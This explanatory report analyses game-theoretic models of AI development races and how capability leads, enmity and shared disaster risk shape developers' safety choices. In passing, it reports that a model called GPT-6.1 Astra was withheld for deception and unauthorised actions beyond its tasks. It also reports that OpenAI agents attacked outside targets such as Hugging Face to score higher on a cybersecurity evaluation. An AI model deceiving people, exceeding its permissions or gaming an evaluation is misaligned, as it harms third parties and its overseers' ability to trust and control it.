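# Capability gaps between leading and lagging AI developers and their effect on safety choices

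## What does it mean for one AI developer to be ahead, and why could it matter for safety?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They compete for customers, staff and investors, and they rarely have equal capabilities. The developer with the highest capability is the leader, and any developer behind it is a laggard. The lead, or gap, is the difference in capability between the leader and the next developer. It can be measured in months, in computing power or, in a mathematical model, on whatever scale that model uses.

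The gap matters for safety because it may change how much risk each developer will accept. Economists have modelled patent races since the late 1970s, but Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that research in those models creates no danger shared by all the competitors. AI research might create such a danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means holding capability development to a speed that safety work can match. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. The standing objection is that a developer that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival.

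### The safety-performance tradeoff

In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it would have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. But it did badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond its task. OpenAI held it back, though press accounts differ on whether the company delayed the model or dropped it. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against its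 unauthorised behaviour. These two traits were closely related.

OpenAI faced a safety-performance tradeoff, a choice between making a system safer and making it more capable or finishing it sooner. A developer can spend more weeks on testing and retraining, or it can release now and collect the revenue. Cutting corners means skipping safety work to gain speed or performance. How much a delay hurts a developer depends on how far behind its rivals are. A developer three months ahead can test for six more weeks and still release first, but one only two weeks ahead would finish the same tests a month behind its closest rival.

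Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models each lab as dividing its computing power between serving customers, capability research and safety research, so chips that run safety experiments cannot also train a stronger model. In Gan's scenario, a lab that puts half its computing power into capability research takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Halving that share lengthens the time to about 22 months, rather than doubling it to 36, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing and extra research computing has diminishing returns.

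Some safety work does not reduce performance. For example, an assistant that deceives its users is a poor product. Amodei also describes a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. The tradeoff between safety and performance is probably greatest where customers cannot see the danger or where the harm would affect someone else.

### Ahead in what?

An AI developer can be ahead of another in present capability, speed of progress, computing power, money or influence, and can lead on one of these measures while trailing on another. Present capability is what a developer's best model can do now. Outsiders see only part of it, since companies use models internally before they release them. Speed of progress is how fast that capability rises. Computing power and money limit how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve. Influence is the power to change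 what other developers do.

A developer can have less computing power than a rival but be growing faster, as Anthropic was compared with OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, used the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres to estimate that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025, though probably still more than a million. But its spending on computing power was growing fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. This matters for safety because a laggard that is already catching up has less reason to take risks than one that is falling further behind.

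A company's total computing power can be a misleading measure of its lead in AI. Epoch AI estimated that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that Google rents much of it to other firms or uses it elsewhere in the business, so its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, cannot use all of it.

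A company's influence on other developers is harder to measure. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, after which those companies take more interest in the practice. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to raise others' standards, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. This is a chief executive's account of his own company's strategy, but the concession deserves some weight because it runs against Anthropic's interest. If he is right, a lead can help one company's practices spread while also leaving everyone less time to adopt them.

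### The prize, enmity and equilibrium

How much risk a developer accepts also depends on what it stands to win and lose. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model a race between states for a decisive military or political advantage. In Gan's model, labs compete for a commercial prize, which they are more likely to win if they arrive earlier. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line, and each firm's profit rises continuously with its own capability and falls as its rival's capability rises. The difference matters because a race is usually more dangerous when a small performance lead brings a much larger chance of victory, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

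Enmity is how bad it is for a developer if a rival wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, sets the value of a developer's own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the developer does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Stafford and colleagues point out that enmity measures desperation to win as much as hatred of the rival. In their illustration, Britain would hardly trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. A company that expects to go bankrupt if it comes second also has high enmity, even if it is on friendly terms with the winner.

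A small example with invented numbers shows what enmity does. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to test fully or cut corners. If they choose alike, each has an even chance of finishing first; if only one cuts corners, that one finishes first. A winner that tested fully always succeeds. A winner that cut corners causes a disaster one time in five, and the disaster ruins both. These are one developer's average payoffs:

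| What the two developers do | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test fully | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| It cuts corners, its rival tests | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It tests, its rival cuts corners | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Both cut corners | 0.56 | 0.72 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. With enmity at 0.6, each developer does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to cut corners. Each then gets 0.56, less than the 0.70 it would get if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

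With enmity at 0.2, the name no longer fits, because a developer whose rival tests now does better by testing too. Mutual testing is therefore an equilibrium. Mutual corner-cutting is still one as well, because a developer that tests alone loses. Which equilibrium the two reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh found a similar result in a much richer model, where racing and pacing are both equilibria at intermediate levels of danger. Whether competition traps AI companies therefore depends on how much they mind losing and how much they fear the disaster.

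### Who a disaster hurts

Disaster risk is the probability that the race ends in a serious accident. Models differ in who bears the harm. In *To regulate or not* (2019), which models a race for AI supremacy, the risk falls only on developers that ignore safety procedures. In the models of Stafford and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan, a disaster ruins every competitor's prospects.

Suppose instead that the disaster in the example above ruins only the developer that caused it, and the other developer then gets its turn. With enmity at 0.2, a developer facing a rival that cuts corners now gets 0.84 by testing and 0.80 by cutting corners. The only equilibrium is then for both to test, because a careful developer can benefit from a careless one's accident. With enmity at 0.6, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

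Sharing the danger weakens caution in another way, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Each lab counts only its own share of the harm that its speed adds. Shared danger can also encourage pre-emption, which means acting before a rival can. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a developer may take a risk to end the race before a more reckless rival causes a disaster. This motive disappears when each developer suffers only from its own mistakes. But a shared danger also gives every competitor a reason to want everyone to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh base their case for voluntary pacing on that common interest.

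In these models, "shared" losses from a disaster are usually losses shared among the competitors. Fudenberg and Koh count only the two firms' lost profits, and add that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also considered losses to society. Gan likewise leaves out losses beyond the labs' own stakes.

Real accidents often harm both the developer and outsiders. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The breach harmed the targets, and Altman said it also forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Amodei judged the economic damage minimal, but warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

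### Two opposed intuitions

Intuitively, a lead gives a developer time to be cautious. In the example, a developer so far ahead that it will finish first whatever it does gets 1 by testing fully and 0.80 by cutting corners, so it tests. People in the industry also think of leads as time they can use. Amodei, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, called a six-week delay "very substantial" among American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies the same reasoning to countries in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, and concludes that the slowdown probably has to be international.

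The opposite intuition is that inequality makes laggards desperate. A developer might be certain to lose if it tests fully but have an even chance of overtaking the leader if it cuts corners. With enmity at 0.6, it gets 0.40 by testing and 0.60 by cutting corners. With enmity at 0.2, it gets 0.80 either way, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. Stafford and colleagues compare such laggards to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind give up. The danger comes from a runner slightly behind, who can still win but only by cheating.

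A lead that no laggard can overturn favours caution, while a lead that can be overturned by taking risks gives the laggard a reason to gamble. These intuitions conflict only over the leads in between, where a careful leader and a reckless laggard may coexist. If a disaster would harm both, the leader's caution does not protect it from an accident caused by the laggard.

### What formal models can show about real companies

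The invented example shows the main use of a formal model, which is to work out what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumption the result depends on. *To regulate or not* used modelling because there was not yet enough data on an AI race. Several years later there is more to observe, but nobody has measured OpenAI's enmity towards Anthropic, or the probability that a given release ends in catastrophe.

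The direction of a result deserves more trust than its size. Gan calculates how much of the extra danger from racing would disappear without a contest for the commercial prize. The share is over 90 percent if development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and 69 percent if it carries a 25 percent chance. The contest matters a good deal in both cases, but the exact share depends on an input that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan states that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of any lab.

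Other results depend on simplifying assumptions that do not hold for real companies. Fudenberg and Koh assume two firms, no direct cost of development, and safety research that advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. When their model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the least risk, and they caution against reading their results too generally. All of these models treat a developer as a single actor with a single set of preferences, so they leave out people like the OpenAI researchers whose concerns led the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

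## Does a bigger lead make the leading developer more careful?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, published as a technical report in 2013 and in *AI & Society* in 2016, a bigger lead gives the leading developer more room for caution. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety. The formula comes from working out what the laggard would gain by overtaking.

### A race in which safety costs speed

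Each developer in the model has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes capability as how quickly a developer could build the AI if it took no precautions, so each unit of safety reduces the developer's speed by one unit.

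Only the winner builds anything. With probability *s* its AI works, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster that ruins every developer. As before, a developer values its own success at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. The disaster could be less severe than human extinction. Bova and colleagues mention one that leads to a complete ban on the technology, which would also leave every developer without a prize.

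The developers choose their safety levels at the same time, and each knows the others' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve versions of the model in which developers know less, and find that extra information can increase the danger.

### Why safety equals the lead divided by enmity

Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The laggard draws level if it accepts safety of *s* − Δ, and overtakes if it goes slightly lower. Overtaking therefore gives it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader builds the AI, and the laggard can expect *s*(1 − *e*). These payoffs are equal when

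*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead, Δ, is at least as large as *e*. If it chose more safety than Δ/*e*, the laggard would do better by overtaking, and if it chose less, it would take a risk that it does not need to take to win.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.6. The laggard's payoff would be 0.3 whether it overtook or stayed behind, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the laggard could overtake with safety of just under 0.5 and get 0.5, compared with 0.4 for staying behind. The leader's payoff would then fall from 0.6 to 0.25.

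The formula gives these disaster risks:

| Lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At enmity 1, a laggard would drop every precaution rather than lose, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows without being overtaken. At lower enmity, the laggard gives up sooner, so the same lead allows more safety. In the top row, where the developers are equal, even slight enmity removes all safety, because each can win by taking slightly fewer precautions than the other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real developers could reach this outcome gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the last reduction.

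The laggard plans to be less careful than the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that its safety is 1 − *e* times the leader's, so in the example it plans for 0.3 against the leader's 0.6. This plan never causes a disaster, because the laggard never builds its AI. But it keeps the leader from being more careful, because the laggard would win if the leader took any further precaution.

### More developers, smaller leads

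Armstrong and colleagues assume that each developer's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. On average, the capabilities of *n* developers divide this range into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the expected lead is µ/(*n* + 1). If µ is 1, the expected lead is a third with two developers, a quarter with three and a sixth with five. At enmity 1, the average disaster risk is 67 percent with two developers, 75 percent with three and 83 percent with five. At enmity 0.5, it rises from 42 percent with two developers to 67 percent with five.

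These results are averages over many possible races. In any one race with equal enmity, the risk depends only on the gap between the top two developers. A new developer that comes third does not change the risk, and one that comes in far ahead of everyone else lowers it. Average risk rises with the number of developers because the top two are more likely to be close together. The result is therefore weak evidence about how one more company would affect risk in an industry where the developers' ranking is already known.

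In two newer models, more competitors also mean more danger, but for reasons unrelated to the lead. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety to speed. In Gan's model, where all labs are equally capable and each keeps its own computing power, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, because each added lab is another rival to take the prize from. If every lab adds a fixed amount of danger, instead of a share of a fixed total, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated, which covered one to five labs.

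The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, developers tend to be far apart in capability and skipping precautions rarely changes who wins, but when µ is small, they are close together and whoever skips the most precautions wins. With two developers and enmity 1, the average disaster risk is 90 percent if µ is 0.3, 67 percent if it is 1, and 30 percent if it is 3. The risk depends only on the ratio of µ to enmity, so tripling µ reduces it as much as cutting enmity to a third. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines µ, but they suggest favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

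### When the leader can lose

In this model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the same payoffs but add luck, so a higher score only improves the odds of winning. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much the odds improve. At a decisiveness of 10, which they treat as high, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 73 percent chance of winning. As decisiveness grows without limit, their result approaches the formula of Armstrong and colleagues.

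The original game has several equilibria, and the formula describes the safest. The others arise because the laggard expects to lose, so it is no worse off planning for even less safety, and the leader must then take fewer precautions to stay ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues provide a useful check on the formula by proving that any amount of luck leaves only one equilibrium, the one that leads back to the formula.

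Luck weakens the effect of a lead. These are the disaster risks at enmity 1, with the last column worked out from the equations of Emery-Xu and colleagues:

| Lead | Highest score always wins | Decisiveness of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 58% |
| 1 | 0% | 18% |

Equally capable developers are now somewhat careful, because giving up safety no longer guarantees a win. A leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses safety of 0.35, slightly more than before. But the laggard chooses safety of only 0.14, and it wins 29 percent of the time.

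If luck matters enough, a lead can even make the race more dangerous. At a decisiveness of 2, equal developers both choose complete safety. If one has a lead of 0.3, it remains completely safe, but the other cuts its safety to 0.86 to improve its chances of winning. The disaster risk rises from zero to about 6 percent, all of it from the laggard.

Nobody knows how much a lead improves a developer's chance of winning the real race. In Gan's scenario, a lab a full year ahead of two equal rivals wins the commercial prize only 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. Gan chose the size of this effect to make the model's labs race at an assumed speed, so the 55 percent figure is not a measurement. The scenario still shows that a model can produce a very fast race even when a long lead is far from decisive.

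### What safety costs

The main conclusion holds without a fixed exchange of speed for safety, though that assumption simplifies the algebra. Suppose instead that the first precautions slow development only slightly and later ones slow it more, so that safety of *s* reduces speed by *s*². At enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 then allows safety of 0.55 instead of 0.3, and the disaster risk falls from 70 to 45 percent. A bigger lead still allows more safety, and small leads allow more than the original formula implies.

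The conclusion assumes that safety work puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety investments are hard to separate from product improvements, so fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. A lagging developer cannot overtake the leader by skipping work that would have improved its own product. The same paper finds that AI companies neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks. The formula fits that research best, because it takes time and brings few sales.

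A lead in productivity may also affect safety differently from a lead in speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how a government subsidy to one developer affects safety when developers divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, subsidising a developer that is already much more productive than the others often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more productive can often reduce it.

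### Whose enmity matters

Armstrong and colleagues give every developer the same enmity, so their formula does not show whose enmity matters. In the derivation, *e* is the laggard's enmity, since it measures what the laggard would lose by staying behind. The leader's own enmity has no effect. A leader that does not care who wins, but has a lead of only 0.3 over a rival with enmity 1, still accepts a 70 percent risk of disaster.

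When there are several laggards, the closest one does not always limit the leader's safety the most. Suppose one laggard is 0.2 behind and has enmity 0.2, while another is 0.4 behind and has enmity 1. The leader could take full precautions if it faced only the nearer laggard, but the more distant one limits its safety to 0.4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when competitors differ in how much they fear a disaster. They assume that autocracies fear disaster less than democracies do. Under that assumption, a democracy chooses less safety when it races an autocracy than when it races another democracy.

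### Disasters worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a model should allow a disaster to cost more than victory is worth, and present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues. This changes the model less than it seems to, because only the relative sizes of the payoffs affect anyone's choice. Enmity is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured relative to winning, so a worse disaster means lower enmity. If the winner takes everything and a disaster costs three times what victory is worth, enmity is 0.25, and a lead of 0.3 is enough for complete safety.

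The original model leaves out enmity above 1, where a developer would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Even then, the leader could take precautions up to the size of its lead without falling behind, because a laggard that already takes no precautions can't catch up by reducing them.

The model of Roussel and colleagues is still a useful test, since it changes other assumptions as well. Two states compete for superintelligence, luck affects who wins, and each can only pause or race. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. When there is little technological uncertainty and the winner takes the whole prize, a lead makes the leader more careful and the laggard less careful. If the two are equal, each will answer a rival's pause with its own only if the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. With a lead of 0.3, the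 leader pauses however small that harm is, even if the laggard races. The laggard will join the pause only if the harm would be at least 3.9 times the value of victory.

If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from about 5 to 18 percent, and the risk of catastrophe is about 3 percent, compared with 15 percent when both race. But Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state succeeds, and they acknowledge that the loser might still build its own system.

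### When the loser also builds

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the laggard never builds anything, so its weak precautions do no harm. The claim that a lead makes the whole race safer depends heavily on this assumption, but AI companies release models throughout the race, whether they are ahead or behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues study what happens when the loser's precautions also affect the disaster risk. Each developer still bears the full slowdown from its own precautions but has less control over whether a disaster happens, so both have less reason to invest in safety. In the simulations with known capabilities, the risk rises steadily as the loser's share of responsibility grows. Even a leader that is likely to win becomes less careful, because its precautions cannot protect it from the laggard's mistakes.

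### One choice at one moment

The order in which developers choose their safety levels also matters. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, a leader that commits first still does best with the safety level of 0.6 that the formula gives. With a lead of 0.1, it does better to commit to complete safety and let the laggard overtake. The laggard then wins with safety of just under 0.9, which gives the leader a payoff of almost 0.45, compared with 0.2 if the leader had followed the formula.

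If the laggard could commit first, the same payoffs would lead to complete safety. With the lead back at 0.3, a laggard that commits to a safety level of 0.7 can no longer overtake, so the leader can take full precautions and still win. The laggard's payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the leader's from 0.6 to 1. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm's commitment to slower, safer development can slow its rivals and leave everyone better off.

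The commitment has to be binding, because once the leader has taken full precautions, the laggard could break its promise, overtake with safety of just under 0.7, and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. A leader that expects this will not take full precautions.

Real developers choose repeatedly, and their positions change. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, a leader can build a lead and then pause. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, technical knowledge grows partly by chance, so a laggard may catch up, and each competitor can wait until it understands the technology better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the risk is lower than in a close race, as Armstrong and colleagues would predict. The exception is a desperate laggard just behind the leader, whose gamble may push the leader to take more risks too.

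## When does a developer that is behind gamble, and when does it give up?

A developer that falls behind can try less hard or try something riskier. In the patent-race models of the early 1980s, laggards mostly gave up, sometimes when the leader was only slightly ahead. In later models, a laggard can also choose its methods, and it often gambles first and gives up only when the gap becomes too large.

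### The discouragement effect

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms seeking the same patent. Each firm pays a steady cost while it does research, and its chance of making the discovery rises with its experience. The patent is valuable enough to justify the research costs of one firm but not two. If one firm starts slightly earlier, it will always have more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. After that it will never leave, and the laggard would lose money by staying. The laggard foresees this and drops out at the start, even if its chance of making the discovery is almost as good as the leader's.

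The result changes if the laggard can jump ahead. This can happen when the research has two stages and chance affects who completes the first. A laggard that does so becomes the favourite, and may drive the former leader out. A delay before firms learn of each other's progress has a similar effect, because a laggard may catch up before the leader can respond. In both versions of the model, Fudenberg and colleagues found that firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and that a firm drops out if its rival gets far enough ahead.

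Whether a developer that is behind gives up depends on more than the size of the gap. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Which player can do this also depends on how much each values the prize, how impatient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, points out that a player further from the finish can make its rival give up if it wants the prize much more. So a lead of a few months might not discourage an AI developer that is richer or more determined than the leader.

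Vickers also solved a model of a race in which progress is uncertain and the first player to complete a set number of stages wins. The table gives each player's rate of effort as a multiple of the prize's value when the leader has one stage left. The last figure in the final column follows from Vickers's effort rates.

| Stages the laggard has left | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
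|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |

Both developers reduce their effort as the gap widens, but the laggard's effort falls faster. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found the same pattern in a related race, where the leader makes more effort than the laggard and both try harder as the gap closes.

In *Dynamic Contests*, Konrad (2010) calls this tendency of a distant competitor to stop trying the discouragement effect, and explains it with a race made up of separate battles. Suppose the leader needs one more victory and the laggard needs two, and each player's chance of winning a battle equals its share of the total effort. If the laggard wins the next battle, the players are level, but each can expect a net gain of only a quarter of the prize because both spend so much on the deciding battle. The next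 battle is therefore worth a quarter of the prize to the laggard and three quarters to the leader. In equilibrium, the laggard spends less than a fifth of what it would spend in a deciding battle between equals, and the leader wins the next battle three times out of four. If the player that spends more always wins, the laggard spends nothing, because a level fight would use up the whole prize.

A discouraged laggard would be good for safety, because it would have little reason to cut corners and the leader could slow down without losing its lead. But the evidence for the theory is mixed. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested the 1987 model in a laboratory and found only limited support for it.

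### Why a laggard may prefer riskier methods

The laggards in these models choose only how much effort to put in. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) also lets them choose how to make progress. Two players pay a running cost to stay in a contest. A safe method moves a player forward at a constant speed, while a risky method moves it by unpredictable amounts and may be slower on average. The prize arrives at a random time and goes to whoever is in front.

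If both players use the safe method, the gap never changes, so the laggard keeps spending with no chance of catching up. The risky method gives it some chance of passing the leader, and it can drop out if the gamble goes badly. The laggard therefore uses the risky method for as long as it stays in the race, however slow that method is on average. Once the gap reaches a certain size, the laggard drops out.

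The laggard keeps gambling from further behind when the prize is more valuable relative to the running cost, and a worse gamble makes it leave sooner. If the risky method's results don't vary at all, even a tiny lead ends the contest at once, as in the first model of Fudenberg and colleagues. The option to gamble therefore keeps some laggards in a race they would otherwise leave. This reasoning suggests that if AI developers expect an enormous prize, some will keep gambling even when they are far behind.

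In Liu's model, leaders usually choose the safe method when the risky one is slower on average. If the risky method is somewhat faster, the leader also adopts it when the laggard is close to dropping out. Good luck would then drive the laggard out, and the leader would probably stay ahead even with bad luck.

Whether a developer that is far behind gambles or gives up depends partly on whether it can save money by leaving the race. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models a contest that nobody can leave, in which players can make their progress more variable without changing its average speed. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. A laggard may also stay because its own progress earns money. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profit rises with a firm's capability, and the laggard always races under the pacing strategy.

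Several other models link falling behind to risk-taking. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* (1987) finds that a laggard is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that require the same effort on average. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the laggard accepts a less promising path because it differs from the leader's. If both took the same path, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the gap would remain. The laggard's choice improves its chance of overtaking, but on average it lets the leader pull further ahead.

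Fund managers who compete for the top ranking face similar incentives. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, find that every manager should start by taking as much risk as possible. In the last period, how much the leader protects its position depends on the size of its lead, while all the others still take as much risk as they can. People may behave this way in AI races too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

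Most of these models consider the risk that a project will fail, not the risk that it will cause a disaster. An AI developer can bet on an unproven design and endanger only its investors' money. A laggard that faces only this kind of risk will accept almost any gamble, because a failed project leaves it little worse off than losing the race. If the gamble could cause a disaster that ruins the laggard too, it has more to lose and may prefer an ordinary defeat.

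### A race to deploy a dangerous technology

Stafford and colleagues model a lagging developer in that position. The competitors in their model are states, but it could also describe companies. Each of the two developers starts every period of the race with a publicly known knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the end of the period, a developer below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level.

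In each period, a developer can wait or deploy the technology. Its options depend on what it knows:

- At level 1, it can deploy only a weak version, which it barely understands. This is full deployment, because it goes to the limit of the developer's knowledge, and it causes a disaster with probability δ₀.
- At level 2, it can fully deploy a stronger version, again with disaster risk δ₀. Or it can deploy partially, using a version as capable as the level 1 technology but better understood. Partial deployment has a lower disaster risk, δ₁.
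- At level 3, the technology is perfectly safe and always works.

Below level 3, an attempt may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both developers, or fail harmlessly, in which case the race continues. If both developers deploy in the same period, the more capable version gets the first chance to end the race. If the versions are equally capable, each has an even chance of going first. The payoffs are equivalent to those in the earlier examples, with a rival's victory worth 1 − *e*.

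A laggard at level 1 that faces a leader at level 2 must weigh the chance that its attempt wins, the chance that it causes a disaster, and the chance of catching up if it waits. The first two determine *p*, the probability that one attempt with the weaker technology ends the race in victory or disaster. Stafford and colleagues hold the disaster risk fixed when they vary *p*, so a higher *p* means a better chance of victory.

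### When the gamble pays

A simplified case, whose threshold differs from the one in the paper, shows why enmity matters so much. Suppose a laggard that waits is certain to lose. If it deploys, there is an 11 percent chance of disaster and a 3 percent chance that it wins. The other 86 percent of the time, nothing happens and the laggard loses anyway.

Waiting gives the laggard 1 − *e*. Deploying gives it 0.03 + 0.86(1 − *e*). Deploying is better when

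0.14*e* > 0.11, or *e* > 0.79.

In general, the laggard does better by deploying than by waiting when enmity times the chance that the attempt ends the race exceeds the disaster risk, or *ep* > δ₀. With enmity at 0.9, it gets 0.116 by deploying and 0.10 by waiting, but with enmity at 0.6, it gets 0.374 by deploying and 0.40 by waiting.

The laggard should gamble only if defeat is more than 79 percent as bad as a disaster, because if it kept trying until something happened, it would cause a disaster 79 percent of the time and win 21 percent of the time. Better technology lowers this threshold. If the same 11 percent disaster risk came with an 11 percent chance of victory, enmity of just over 0.5 would be enough. But if the laggard had no chance of victory, it would wait at any enmity below 1, because its attempt could only turn a defeat into something worse.

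*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that government officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Russia may have set a precedent by developing tactical nuclear weapons further than other countries have. They also write that Meta knowingly used algorithms that promoted anger-provoking content to protect Facebook's declining market share.

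### When a tie is safer than a gap

The full model adds the laggard's chance of catching up and the leader's own choices. Stafford and colleagues compare the lowest disaster risk that any equilibrium allows when the developers are at levels 2 and 1 with the lowest risk when both are at level 2. Their Proposition 2 applies when partial deployment is safe enough, full deployment has an intermediate risk, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or quickly enough. It divides races into three groups:

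- If *ep* ≤ 2δ₁, nobody deploys before the technology is perfectly safe, so there is no disaster risk in either case.
- If 2δ₁ < *ep* ≤ τ, a tie is more dangerous than a gap. The laggard waits, and would deploy only if it caught up.
- If *ep* > τ, a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The laggard deploys its weaker technology at once.

The threshold τ depends on the other features of the race. The lower threshold, 2δ₁, comes from the case where two developers are tied at level 2. If both wait for level 3, they have an equal chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 1 − *e*/2. A developer that deploys partially avoids the expected loss of *e*/2 with probability *p*, but causes a disaster with probability δ₁. It gains by deploying only if *pe*/2 is greater than δ₁, or equivalently if *pe* is greater than 2δ₁.

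Because the conditions multiply enmity by *p*, a high value of one can partly make up for a low value of the other, but neither is sufficient alone. A determined laggard still waits if its technology is hopeless, as does a capable one that hardly minds losing.

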